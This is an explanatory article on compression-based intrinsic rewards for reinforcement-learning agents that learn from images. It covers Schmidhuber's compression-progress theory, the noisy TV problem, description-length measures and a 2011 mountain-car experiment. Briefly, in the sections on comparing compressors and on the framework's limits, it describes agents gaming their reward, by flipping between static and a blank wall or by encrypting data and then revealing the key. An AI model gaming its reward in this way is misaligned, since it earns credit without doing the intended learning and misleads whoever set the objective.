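# Compression as an intrinsic reward for agents that learn from images

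## Compressing images and rewarding an agent: the basic terms

Compression-based intrinsic motivation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program, or agent, has a learned component that compresses what it observes, and some or all of its reward depends on the results of that compression. The methods are meant for agents that receive images from a camera or game screen but get little feedback on whether they are succeeding. The idea goes back to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 1990s, and researchers were still testing versions of it in 2026.

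### Agents, images and rare rewards

Reinforcement learning proceeds in time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. In *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent's goal is a policy that maximises the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, describe the reward function as "the only mechanism that shapes behavior" in this framework. An agent therefore learns nothing useful from an uninformative reward.

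Images make learning harder, partly because they are large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels holds 7,056 numbers. The total grows when the agent receives several frames at once, which it often needs because a single frame does not show, for example, which way a ball is moving. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) lists this missing information as one reason why learning from vision takes so much data.

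There is some direct evidence that raw pixels hold agents back. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on a group of Atari games it labels "Human-Optimal", agents given 64 by 64 colour images did much worse than agents given a compact learned code. The paper's hypothesis is that a network given pixels has to learn what the picture contains as well as what to do about it, in the same number of game steps that a network given the code has to learn only what to do.

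The other difficulty is the task reward, which the environment gives for doing the task. A running game score is a dense reward because it changes often and reflects small improvements in play. With dense rewards, an agent can learn with crude exploration, such as taking its best-known action most of the time and a random one occasionally. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that such undirected methods become unreliable when rewards are sparse. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for opening a door, which takes one particular sequence of 20 actions, with four actions available at each step. An agent acting at random has a 1 in 4²⁰ chance of finding the sequence on each try, or about one in a trillion. Until it does, every reward is zero, so the agent has no information for improving its policy.

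One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own learning or observations rather than from success at the task. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual combination as r = rᵉ + η·rⁱ, where rᵉ is the task reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward and η is a weight that may shrink over time. They warn that an intrinsic reward that never fades permanently changes the problem, so the agent may settle on a policy that is no longer the best one for the task. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments with only an intrinsic reward.

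### Encoder, code and decoder

A compressor is a learned model with two parts. The encoder maps an observation o to a shorter code z, and the decoder maps z to a reconstruction ô of the observation. The compression is lossless if ô always equals o, and lossy otherwise.

*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2022) uses the JPEG image format to illustrate lossy compression. JPEG applies a fixed linear transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, then rounds the resulting coefficients to integers, which loses information. It then stores the integers losslessly. A neural compressor follows the same steps but replaces the fixed transforms with learned networks, so it can adapt to the images it is used on. This matters for an agent because a robot that operates only in one building needs a compressor suited to that building rather than to photographs in general.

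The usual measure of what a lossy compressor gets wrong is the reconstruction error,

d = ½‖o − ô‖²,

that is, half the sum of the squared differences between each original pixel and its reconstruction. Take an image of four pixels with values 10, 10, 200 and 200, and a reconstruction with values 12, 10, 197 and 200. The differences are 2, 0, 3 and 0 in size, their squares add up to 13, and d is 6.5. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2018) interprets reconstruction error as the amount of information lost on the way through the compressor and back.

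### Why prediction and compression are the same problem

For lossless compression the natural measure is the number of bits in the code. Suppose a model treats 1,024 images as equally likely. One can number them and store any of them as a 10-bit number. Each image has probability 1/1,024, and minus the base-2 logarithm of 1/1,024 is 10. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 extends this to unequal probabilities: the best code spends about

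−log₂ p bits

on an item to which the model gives probability p. This quantity is the item's code length. Likely items get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes, much as Morse code gives the letter "e" a single dot.

Arithmetic coding comes within two bits of that length for a whole message. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, divides that piece among the possible second symbols, and so on. If the letter "a" has probability 1/5 each time and comes first in the ordering, "a" corresponds to the interval from 0 to 0.2 and "aa" to the interval from 0 to 0.04. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole message, and a narrower interval takes more binary digits to specify. The width of the final interval is the product of all the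 predicted probabilities, so the number of digits is close to minus the logarithm of that product. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the message.

In an image the symbols are pixels, and the model predicts each pixel from those before it. Good predictions keep the interval wide and the file short. Conversely, a compressor that stores an image in ℓ bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2^−ℓ. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, to generate the missing right halves of photographs. The results were noisy, but they show that a compressor can actually be used as a predictor. An agent that trains a model to predict its camera images is also training a compressor for them.

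Reconstruction error fits into the same scheme if the model's probability for an image follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance 1 around the reconstruction ô. The negative natural logarithm of the probability density is then ½‖o − ô‖² plus a constant. This explains the factor ½ in the formula for d. Burda and colleagues rely on this correspondence when they use squared error as a measure of surprise. But rebuilding the image also requires the code z, which takes up bits of its own, so a small reconstruction error means a short total description only if z is also short.

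### Counting the bits of the model

The decoder needs the model as well as the code, and a fair account of compression charges for both. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* states the resulting two-part code as a sum,

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis, or model, and L(D | H) is the number of bits that describe the data with the model's help. The best model is the one with the smallest total. A more elaborate model is worth having only if it saves more bits on the data than it costs to write down.

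A model can take up far more space than the data it compresses. Delétang and colleagues used the language model Chinchilla 70B to compress one gigabyte of greyscale image patches. Without counting the model, the output was 48.0% of the original size in the paper's table of results (the abstract gives 43.4%), against 58.5% for the image format PNG. But the model's 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, and including them raises the figure to 14,048%. With more data, the model would add a smaller percentage. That would not be enough to compress random data, on which Chinchilla reached 100.8% even without counting the model. No lossless method can shorten every possible input, because there are fewer short codes than long inputs.

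The model term is also awkward to define for neural networks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, observe that the network's weights must be rounded to a chosen precision before their bits can be counted, and that this choice affects the balance between the two parts. They instead use the prequential code. Sender and receiver start from the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first block of data with it, both sides train on that block, the sender encodes the next block with the improved network, and so on. The sender never has to transmit the weights, because the receiver can reproduce them by repeating the training.

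The model term also separates compression progress from learning progress, which writers often treat as synonyms. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) defines compression progress as the fall in the two-part total, including the model term. Learning progress is the fall in a model's error or other loss, and it usually ignores the model's size. This difference can disappear in practice. If a network has a fixed number of weights and each weight takes two bytes, L(H) is the same before and after training and cancels out, so compression progress is just the fall in the code length of the data.

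### Error, quality and progress

Code length can be used to define three different rewards, all loosely called compression or curiosity. As an example, an agent can look at a blank wall, at a television full of static, or into a room it has not seen before. The figures below are illustrative. For scale, an uncompressed colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes 98,304 bits.

| Scene | Code length before learning (bits) | Code length after learning (bits) | Compression progress (bits) |
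|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Static | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| New room | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

An agent rewarded for error, meaning for images that compress badly, goes to the static and stays there, because the static still takes 100,000 bits to encode after any amount of training. This is the noisy TV problem. A noisy TV shows unpredictable images from which nothing can be learned, and it traps agents whose reward is prediction error. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) explains that this happens because each frame of white noise is independent of the one before, so the model's error never decays and neither does the reward.

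Reversing the sign gives a reward for compression quality, so the agent gets more reward for images that compress well. This agent faces the wall and never has a reason to leave, because the wall compresses to 100 bits, fewer than the room needs even after the compressor has learned the room as well as it can.

An agent rewarded for compression progress goes to the room, where the code length falls by 40,000 bits. On a later visit, the room takes 20,000 bits to encode from the start. If the compressor has nothing more to learn there, the agent makes no progress and gets no reward, so an unfamiliar place becomes more attractive. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, makes the same argument with an agent in the dark and an agent in front of white noise, and calls the data boring in both cases.

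Schmidhuber insists on comparing the old and new compressors on the same data. If the reward were based on successive images instead, an agent that turned from the static to the wall would reduce its code length from 100,000 bits to 100 and collect a large reward, although its compressor had learned nothing. It could then turn back to the static and repeat the move for another reward.

Progress depends on the compressor as well as the scene. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π, which a very short program can generate but which looks like noise to a simple statistical learner. An agent with such a learner would get no more reward from a screen of digits of π than from static. Similarly, an agent earns nothing from a room full of learnable structure if its compressor is too weak to find that structure.

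Information gain is closely related to compression progress. It measures how far an observation shifts a model's probabilities over possible explanations of the world. If two explanations start at 50% each and an observation moves them to 90% and 10%, the gain is about 0.53 bits. A frame of static that both explanations predict equally badly leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the gain is zero.

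### Two jobs for one compressor

A compressor can do two independent jobs for an agent. It can shorten the policy's input, so that the policy reads a short code instead of thousands of pixels, and it can supply a reward. In the experiments of Burda and colleagues, the policy always read raw pixels, and they used the learned or random codes, which they call features, only to compute the reward. The codes still mattered, because agents whose reward came from prediction errors on raw pixels did badly in every environment in the comparison. Burda and colleagues suggest this was probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors.

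A code that is good for one job may not be good for the other. Burda and colleagues want codes that are compact, keep the important information and stay stable over time. A compressor that minimises squared error may not keep what matters, because it weights every pixel equally. In a game on an 84 by 84 screen, a ball of four pixels is less than a thousandth of the picture. A compressor could leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and the policy would then have no information about where the ball is. Stability is also a problem, because compression progress requires the compressor to keep changing. When the encoder changes, the same scene produces a different code, and the policy has to adapt. Experiments on agents that learn from images, from a simulated car in 2011 to the comparisons of 2026, have tested both jobs.

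## Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvements in compression

The reward for compression progress developed from an earlier reward for prediction error. In 1990 Schmidhuber designed an agent from two recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. One network predicted the agent's next inputs, and the other, the controller, chose its actions. Part of the controller's reward was proportional to the predictor's error. Schmidhuber expected the agent to seek out situations it predicted badly. As the predictor learned from them, the error and the reward would fall, and the agent would get bored and move on.

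In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) later labelled this Curiosity Principle 1. He conceded that it rested on the optimistic assumption that a predictor improves wherever its error is high.

### The 1991 repair

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) gave two reasons why the assumption fails. The first is the noisy TV problem. The second is that a network learns the rules of some parts of an environment quickly, and those of other parts slowly or never. A reward for error is highest for the hard parts, although a sensible learner would begin with the easy ones. He proposed rewarding improvements in the predictor instead, an idea later called Curiosity Principle 2.

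Schmidhuber's 1991 system estimated how reliable its own predictions were. A world model M predicted the environment's next reaction, and a second network C learned to predict the size of M's error in each situation. After every step, both networks trained on the outcome. The intrinsic reward was the resulting change in C's output, so the agent was rewarded when the error predicted by C fell.

Suppose one state returns a random 0 or 1 after every action. M's best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. C soon outputs 0.5 and stops changing, so the reward drops to about zero even though M's error stays at 0.5.

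A variant used a network H that learned to predict how much M's output would change through training. The reward was the absolute value of H's prediction. In a random state, M's output rises after one observation and falls after the next, so H learns to expect a change near zero. If the system rewarded the absolute size of each change instead, the rises and falls would not cancel, and the agent would again be rewarded for noise.

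The controller learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. It could therefore pass through familiar states to reach ones where learning was still possible. In a test world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, M's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, which wasted much of its time on states with nothing to learn. The experiment compared the method only with random search, so it does not show that rewarding improvement works better than rewarding error, which was the paper's main argument.

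Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, reviews the systems that followed. A 1995 version measured improvement as information gain. Between 1997 and 2002 he built a pair of opposing modules that proposed small programs to each other as experiments and bet reward on the results. The module that predicted wrongly lost reward to the other, so each could gain reward only from regularities that its opponent had not yet learned. Computation took time, which lowered the reward per unit of time and gave both modules an incentive to choose experiments that needed little computation.

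### The four parts of the framework

In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber presents these systems as approximations of one general design. The first part of the design is a complete record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. He argues that storing such a record is feasible by estimating how much a person could store. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If half of them store raw data at 6 bits each, they can hold 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 100,000 bits for each second of a lifetime of 3 × 10⁹ seconds. He compares this rate to that of a film of reasonable resolution. It is also roughly the rate of one uncompressed 64 by 64 colour image per second, so an agent with a camera and the same storage rate would have to compress its record or keep fewer frames.

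The second part is a compressor that keeps training on the record. It may be a neural network that predicts some of the stored data from the rest. The third is a reward proportional to compression progress. The fourth is a separate reinforcement learning algorithm that searches for actions that increase this reward.

Keeping the fourth part separate lets the agent anticipate progress in places it has never visited. In Schmidhuber's example, each red box in an environment holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds white noise. An opened red box soon stops producing reward because the compressor has learned its pattern. But the controller can still learn the simple rule of opening the next unopened red box.

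The framework specifies what the agent should maximise but not which compressor or learning algorithm it should use. This makes it widely applicable but hard to test, since an agent may fail because of the wrong compressor or a weak controller rather than the wrong reward. The framework also assumes that a better explanation of the past will help with later tasks. Schmidhuber accepts that one can always design an environment where relying on this assumption makes performance worse. Critics have also objected that an agent could earn reward by encrypting data and then revealing the key.

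### Measuring a compressor and its progress

Let h(≤t) be the record up to time t, and let p be a program that reproduces it exactly. The simplest performance measure in the appendix of the 2008 paper is the program's length in bits:

C_l(p, h(≤t)) = l(p).

A lower score is better. Because p must regenerate the whole record, its length includes both the predictive model and the corrections for the model's mistakes, as in the two-part code. The lowest possible score is essentially the record's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No general method can find that program, so a real compressor gives only an upper bound on its length.

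A short program may take very long to run. The second measure therefore adds the logarithm of the running time τ:

C_lτ(p, h(≤t)) = l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h(≤t)).

Halving a program's running time lowers its score by one bit. A program of 1,000 bits that takes 2²⁰ steps scores 1,020. A program of 1,005 bits that takes 2¹⁰ steps scores 1,015, which is better even though the program is longer.

The intrinsic reward compares the compressor before and after learning. In its most obvious form it is

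r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, uses nearly the same notation to relate the 1990 agent to the reward for compression improvement. Setting C to the squared error on the latest input alone and deleting the second term gives the 1990 agent's reward for prediction error.

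### Why both compressors must face the same record

Both terms contain h(≤t+1), so the old compressor also has to encode the newest observation, which it has not trained on. If that observation is a frame of static that takes 100,000 bits to encode, those bits appear in both terms and cancel out. If only the new compressor had to encode the frame, the agent would lose 100,000 points just because the record had grown.

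Scoring the compressor on the whole record also penalizes the agent for forgetting. A neural network that trains on images of one room may get worse at compressing images of another. If the reward covered only recent images, an agent could move back and forth between two rooms and collect a reward each time its compressor relearned what it had lost. When the reward covers the whole record, the extra bits needed for one room are subtracted from the bits saved on the other.

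Schmidhuber considers an agent that computes the best possible linear predictor for its entire record at every step. This agent's reward can never be negative, because the new predictor is optimal for the current record and so cannot do worse on it than the old one. If the predictor is instead a neural network trained by small adjustments, the reward can fall below zero after a bad update.

The drawback is that the time needed to score a compressor grows in proportion to the length of the record. For example, a camera that takes ten images per second collects 864,000 in a day. An agent that scored the old and new compressors on the whole record after each image would process images about 750 billion times by the end of the day. In 2006 Schmidhuber knew of no experiment that had used a full-record measure. His own systems had measured the recent effects of learning instead, and he acknowledged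 that such shortcuts ignore potentially misleading side effects of a model that keeps changing.

Researchers are still looking for versions that require less computation. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes a research agenda in which the agent updates its model at the start of a segment of H time steps, then scores the old and new models on that segment. The reward therefore reflects whether the update improved the predictions that followed. The computation per segment stays constant as the agent's history grows, but the reward arrives H steps late and doesn't reflect damage to older knowledge unless that damage shows within the segment. Csaky also subtracts penalties for observation, action, computation and memory.

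### The asynchronous algorithm

A robot cannot stand still while its compressor works through an ever longer record. Schmidhuber therefore splits the agent into two processes that run side by side. The controller goes through these steps at every moment of the agent's life:

1. Choose and carry out an action, using some or all of the record.
2. Observe the result.
3. Check whether the compressor process has issued a reward. If it has not, set the intrinsic reward to zero.
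4. Update the policy with the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The compressor process runs at its own pace:

1. Keep the current compressor as p_old and the current record as h_old.
2. Score p_old on h_old.
3. Train on h_old to obtain a new compressor, p_new.
4. Score p_new on h_old.
5. Issue the reward C(p_old, h_old) − C(p_new, h_old), then start again.

Steps 2 to 4 may each take many time steps, and some of the training can happen while the agent "sleeps". The record h_old stays fixed throughout, so the comparison remains fair even though new observations keep arriving.

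The drawback is a long delay. If one round takes an hour, the reward for entering an interesting room may arrive when the agent is somewhere else, as a single number covering thousands of actions. The controller then has to learn which of those actions led to the reward. Schmidhuber suggests giving the controller extra inputs that mark events such as the start of an evaluation, but he admits that the delay may place a heavy burden on the learning algorithm.

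### Why no computer can select the best actions

An ideal controller would choose the action that maximises the expected sum of all future intrinsic rewards,

u(t) = E_μ [ r_int(t+1) + … + r_int(T) | h(≤t) ],

where T is the end of the agent's life and μ is the probability distribution that governs the world. For an ordinary compressor, each reward in the sum is easy enough to compute once it falls due. The trouble lies in forecasting it, because the agent does not know μ. The rewards also shrink as the compressor learns, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms come with no guarantee of optimal behaviour in that situation.

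Schmidhuber's theoretical answer builds on work by Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter. It replaces μ with a weighted mixture of all the distributions in a very broad class, which covers any world whose probabilities a computer program can compute. The agent updates this mixture using its record, compares possible sequences of actions, and takes the first action of the best one. Hutter calls this agent AIXI. The mixture contains infinitely many distributions, so no machine can evaluate it in finite time.

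Hutter also designed a computable variant, but its guarantee allows for an enormous constant slowdown. Schmidhuber's own alternative, the Gödel machine, rewrites its code whenever it finds a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. Schmidhuber treats these designs as a standard for practical agents, which have to rely on approximations. Later researchers used such approximations, including in a humanoid robot built on the framework.

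### Interest as the first derivative of beauty

The framework also contains a theory of taste. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, identifies the beauty of some data, for a given observer, with how briefly that observer can encode them. Interest is then the rate at which this beauty grows as the observer learns. For data D and an observer in state O(t), the formula of 2008 is

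I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t.

The 2008 text describes beauty, B, as proportional to the number of bits needed to encode a picture, which would make the most complicated pictures the most beautiful. The 2010 review corrects this by defining B as minus the number of bits. With that sign, beauty corresponds to compression quality and interest to compression progress.

Suppose an observer stores faces as deviations from a typical face. A face close to the typical one needs few extra bits, so it counts as beautiful, but the observer soon has nothing more to learn from it. This explains why people tire of a song they still consider good. The account also allows for differences between listeners. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music appeals more to people who have studied its rules because they can find its structure. His account doesn't require the universal ideal ratio of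 order to complexity that earlier theorists had looked for.

The theory leaves out much of what people call beautiful. Schmidhuber excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the charm of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, because he attributes both to external rewards. The exclusion is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute with everyday examples, since a defender can attribute almost any counterexample to an external reward.

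The evidence in the 2008 paper consists mostly of illustrations, such as a drawing of a face built on a simple geometric grid, and Schmidhuber's memory of grinning in the mirror while learning to juggle. He also cites work by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who found that a measure of information gain explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. To test his central claim, he proposes an experiment in which people learn to predict sequences of events and rate their enjoyment as they learn. If he is right, enjoyment should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and vanish when the predictions become perfect or stop improving.

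### Can past progress predict future progress?

The formulas do not remove a practical weakness of the reward, which is that an agent finds out how much it could learn from something only after it has put in the effort to learn it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (May 2026) argue that a useful measure of interest has to account for future progress, and they ask whether an agent can use the course of its past progress to predict how much is still to come.

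One could train another network to forecast progress, much as the 1991 system did, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber list several obstacles. The correct forecast keeps changing as the compressor learns, each training example may require a full round of learning, and it is hard to tell which item in a large batch of data caused an improvement. They therefore turn to a theoretical setting where they can calculate the correct forecast.

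Here, B is everything the agent has already compressed, and o is a new object. Together they form one string of bits, x. If o is noise, x compresses no better than B did. If o has a pattern of its own, the gain in compression is limited to o. The most interesting case is an object that makes B easier to describe, as when a new observation reveals the rule behind many old ones, or an object that B makes easier to describe.

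The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kʳ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps. When r is small, the only program fast enough may be one that contains x and prints it. A larger r allows shorter but slower programs. For example, storing the first 10,000 decimal digits of π directly takes about 33,000 bits, but when r is large enough for a short program to calculate them, Kʳ is a small fraction of that.

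A graph of Kʳ(x) against r is the string's profile. It starts near the length of the string, never rises, and ends at the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. Each drop is a discovery that became possible with that amount of computation. This raises the question of whether a profile observed up to some limit will drop again beyond it.

### Stagnation and the chance of another drop

Herrmann and Schmidhuber calculate the odds using a related profile, in which a model is a set of strings that includes x. A full description of x consists of the model plus a number that picks x out of the set. Adding one bit to the model can always halve the set, which shortens the number by one bit and leaves the total length unchanged. A drop occurs when a more complex model shortens the number by more bits than it adds to the model.

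Let m̂ be the complexity of the model at the last observed drop, and t the complexity up to which the profile is known. The difference t − m̂ is the stagnation length, and the probability of any further drop is

2^(−(t − m̂) + O(log n̂)),

where n̂ is the length of the string.

The proof works by counting strings. If the best description so far has k̂ bits, including m̂ for the model, the other k̂ − m̂ bits are patternless, so about 2^(k̂ − m̂) strings fit the model. A string with a later drop needs a model of at least t bits and a shorter total, which leaves fewer than k̂ − t patternless bits. There are only about 2^(k̂ − t) such strings, and dividing this by the first count gives 2^(−(t − m̂)). A later drop is therefore most likely at model sizes just above those already reached.

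With a stagnation length of 20 bits, the main term gives odds of about one in a million. But the term O(log n̂) stands for an unknown factor that may grow as a power of the string's length. For a string of a million bits, that factor could be a million or more. The formula is therefore informative only when the stagnation is much longer than the logarithm of the string's length.

The result also concerns stagnation measured in bits of model complexity rather than in running time. Converting bits to time requires the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps that a program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any computable function, so each additional bit of stagnation corresponds to a vast increase in running time. Although the chance of a discovery falls exponentially per bit, it therefore falls extremely slowly per step.

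Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory favours tasks on which progress was recent, and the number and size of earlier drops make almost no difference. This conflicts with many existing methods, which favour tasks on which the most recent progress was large.

### How the assumed world changes the forecast

Any such probability depends on which strings the world is likely to produce. The Length Prior gives all strings of the same length the same probability, as if a monkey typed them bit by bit. Under the Algorithmic Prior, the monkey instead types a program and the world runs it, so strings that short programs can produce are much more likely than patternless strings of the same length.

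The chance of another drop falls exponentially with stagnation under both priors. If a string does drop again, it is expected to save only about 2 more bits under the Length Prior, but half of the remaining gap, k̂ − t, under the Algorithmic Prior. For a gap of 1,000 bits, that is about 500 bits. At that gap, a further drop is also about 999 times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior, so the expected progress is roughly 250,000 times as large. This factor grows with the square of the gap.

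A third option, the Speed Prior, penalises programs that run long. Under this prior, expected future progress is close to zero because later drops would need Busy Beaver running times.

### Tests on small computers

No physical machine can reach those running times, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. On each system, they ran all programs up to a certain length, stopped any that had not finished after 100,000 steps, and built profiles for the outputs that several programs had produced at different speeds.

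| System | How it computes | Programs tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag system | Reads the first symbol of a word, deletes the first two symbols and appends a string that depends on the symbol read | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a row of 512 cells, each according to its own value and its two neighbours' values | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Runs a minimal programming language, here with seven instructions | About 2.3 billion |

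In all three tests, the average remaining progress shrank as the number of steps since the last progress grew, and the Algorithmic Prior gave higher expectations than the Length Prior. The horizontal axis was actual running time, so the tests support the practical version of the claim more directly than the proof does. The main departure from the theory was that the Speed Prior gave higher expectations than predicted. On Rule 110, its expectations came close to those of the Algorithmic Prior, because no program there finishes very quickly.

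The programs were very short, at most 25 bits for Rule 110 and 11 instructions for Brainfuck. Running every program also identified the best available description at each time limit, which nobody knows for a collection of photographs.

### From bit strings to image compressors

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest how the theory might apply to neural networks. Running time becomes the number of training steps, and the height of the profile becomes the bits for the weights plus the bits for the data. A network that merely memorises its images moves bits from the data to the weights without lowering the total. A network that learns, for example, how shadows fall can lower the total because it can encode many images in fewer bits.

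The transfer depends on their stated assumption that a well-calibrated network stays close to the best possible profile. They did not test this assumption on networks or images. Training follows a single path through the possible models, and it can stall because the learning rate is wrong or the network is too small. An agent that watched only the training curve could mistake such a stall for a sign that the scene has nothing left to learn. The agent's record also grows with every frame, whereas the theorem concerns a fixed string.

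Camera images are unlikely to follow any of the three priors either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that in richly structured domains, such as biological systems or the weather, one discovery tends to lead to the next, and that a long history of steady progress would then be a better guide than the date of the last success. For an agent with an image compressor, they advise keeping track of how recently each kind of scene yielded substantial progress. This takes little extra computation, because the agent already calculates progress for its reward, but the proofs and the three tests don't establish how long a scene must stagnate before the agent should give up on it.

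## Evolved controllers that see compressed images: mountain car and Atari

Schmidhuber's framework left open which compressor and which learning algorithm an agent should use. Cuccu, Luciw, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2011), in *Intrinsically Motivated Neuroevolution for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried one combination on images. Their compressor both shortened the controller's input and supplied an intrinsic reward. A controller earned that reward by finding images that the compressor reconstructed badly, not by making compression progress, so the system is closer to Schmidhuber's 1990 agent than to his later theory.

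The team trained its controllers by neuroevolution, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a neural network's weights. The algorithm tries many sets of weights, scores each set's fitness after a complete run of the task, and uses the better sets to produce new ones. Learning takes place only between runs. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, a later paper in the same line, notes that neuroevolution generally does worse when there are many weights. A network that reads an image directly needs a weight for each connection between a pixel and a neuron, so compressing the image first makes the search much smaller.

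### A mountain car that sees only a picture

In the mountain car task, a car must get from a valley to the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so the controller must first back the car up the opposite slope to gain momentum. In the standard version, the controller receives two numbers, the car's position and velocity, whereas in the 2011 version it received a 450-pixel picture of the whole scene.

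Because a single picture does not show which way the car is moving, the controllers were recurrent networks.

Each generation went through the following loop:

1. The evolutionary algorithm produces a population of 20 networks.
2. Each network drives the car. The compressor encodes every image, and the network receives the code.
3. For each network, the system keeps the one image that the compressor reconstructed worst.
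4. The reconstruction error of that image enters the network's fitness, together with the number of steps the car took to reach the goal.
5. The algorithm uses the fitness values to update its search.
6. The compressor trains on the images collected, and the next generation begins.

The compressor changes only between generations, so all 20 networks in a generation receive images compressed in the same way. The controllers supply the compressor's training images, and the compressor affects which controllers survive.

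The authors add steps and error without stating the sign convention, so the formula is ambiguous. Fewer steps are better, but the system is meant to favour a larger error. Minimising the plain sum would penalise novelty, and maximising it would favour slow driving. One of the two terms needs a minus sign for the method to work as described.

### Eight prototypes in place of 450 pixels

The compressor used vector quantization, which represents images by a small set of prototypes. Each prototype is itself an image, here with 450 values, and the 2011 system had eight of them. When a training image x arrives, the algorithm finds the nearest prototype p and moves it towards the image:

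p ← (1 − α)p + αx.

The other seven prototypes stay where they are. The learning rate α falls as a prototype learns from more images, so older prototypes move less. The simplest such schedule sets α to 1/n for the prototype's nth image. The prototype is then the average of all the images it has won, and the hundredth image moves it only a hundredth of the way toward that image. This keeps the code fairly stable for the controllers, but an old prototype adapts slowly if the car begins to reach new places.

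In such a system, each prototype acts as a feature detector, and its value in the code is the similarity between the prototype and the current image (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2021, *Playing Atari with few neurons*). The mountain car controller therefore received eight numbers, one for each prototype.

The number of weights fell from 1,359 to 33. Both totals fit a network of three neurons, each receiving every input and the previous outputs of all three neurons, since 3 × (450 + 3) = 1,359 and 3 × (8 + 3) = 33.

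The team searched for these weights with separable natural evolution strategies. This algorithm stores a bell curve for each weight, with a mean and a spread, rather than a fixed population of networks. It draws 20 networks at random from these curves, evaluates them, then moves the means towards the weights of the better networks and widens or narrows the spreads. "Separable" means that it ignores correlations between weights. For 33 weights it stores 66 numbers, whereas a version that tracked every correlation would need 594. For the 1,359 weights of the raw-image network, the totals are 2,718 and about 925,000.

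### When the intrinsic reward helped

The team compared four conditions: evolved networks that read raw images, networks with random weights, evolved networks that read the compressed code, and evolved networks that read the code and also received the reward for badly reconstructed images. It ran each condition 20 times. Each run lasted 35 generations and tested 700 networks.

Evolution on raw images took about 20 times as long to run. The intrinsic reward made little difference in the ordinary task, but it helped in a harder version with stronger gravity and 500 steps. Task fitness was flat in that version because controllers that fail to reach the goal all use the same number of steps, so the algorithm had no basis for selecting among them.

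This pattern may arise because natural evolution strategies usually convert fitness values into ranks before updating the search, so only the order of the networks matters. If 20 networks all fail, the reconstruction error alone determines their order, however small it is. If one network reaches the goal in 200 steps and another in 300, a difference of a few points in reconstruction error is unlikely to change their order. Adding the two terms would then approximate a sensible schedule, in which novelty counts until the first success and the task counts afterwards. But this depends on the scale of the error, which grows with the size and contrast of the images.

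The experiment used only two versions of one small task, so it cannot show how often such flat stretches occur in other tasks. It separates the compressor's two functions, producing the code and producing the reward, because one condition used the code without the reward.

### What squared pixel error registers

The reward depends on what counts as a badly reconstructed image. Suppose the car is a block of 3 by 3 pixels with value 1 on a background of 0, and a prototype shows the car in one place. In plain vector quantization the nearest prototype serves as the reconstruction. The reconstruction error d, half the sum of the squared pixel differences, then changes as follows when the car moves sideways:

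| Distance from the prototype's car | Pixels that differ | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 columns | 0 | 0 |
| 1 column | 6 | 3 |
| 2 columns | 12 | 6 |
| 3 columns | 18 | 9 |
| 10 columns | 18 | 9 |

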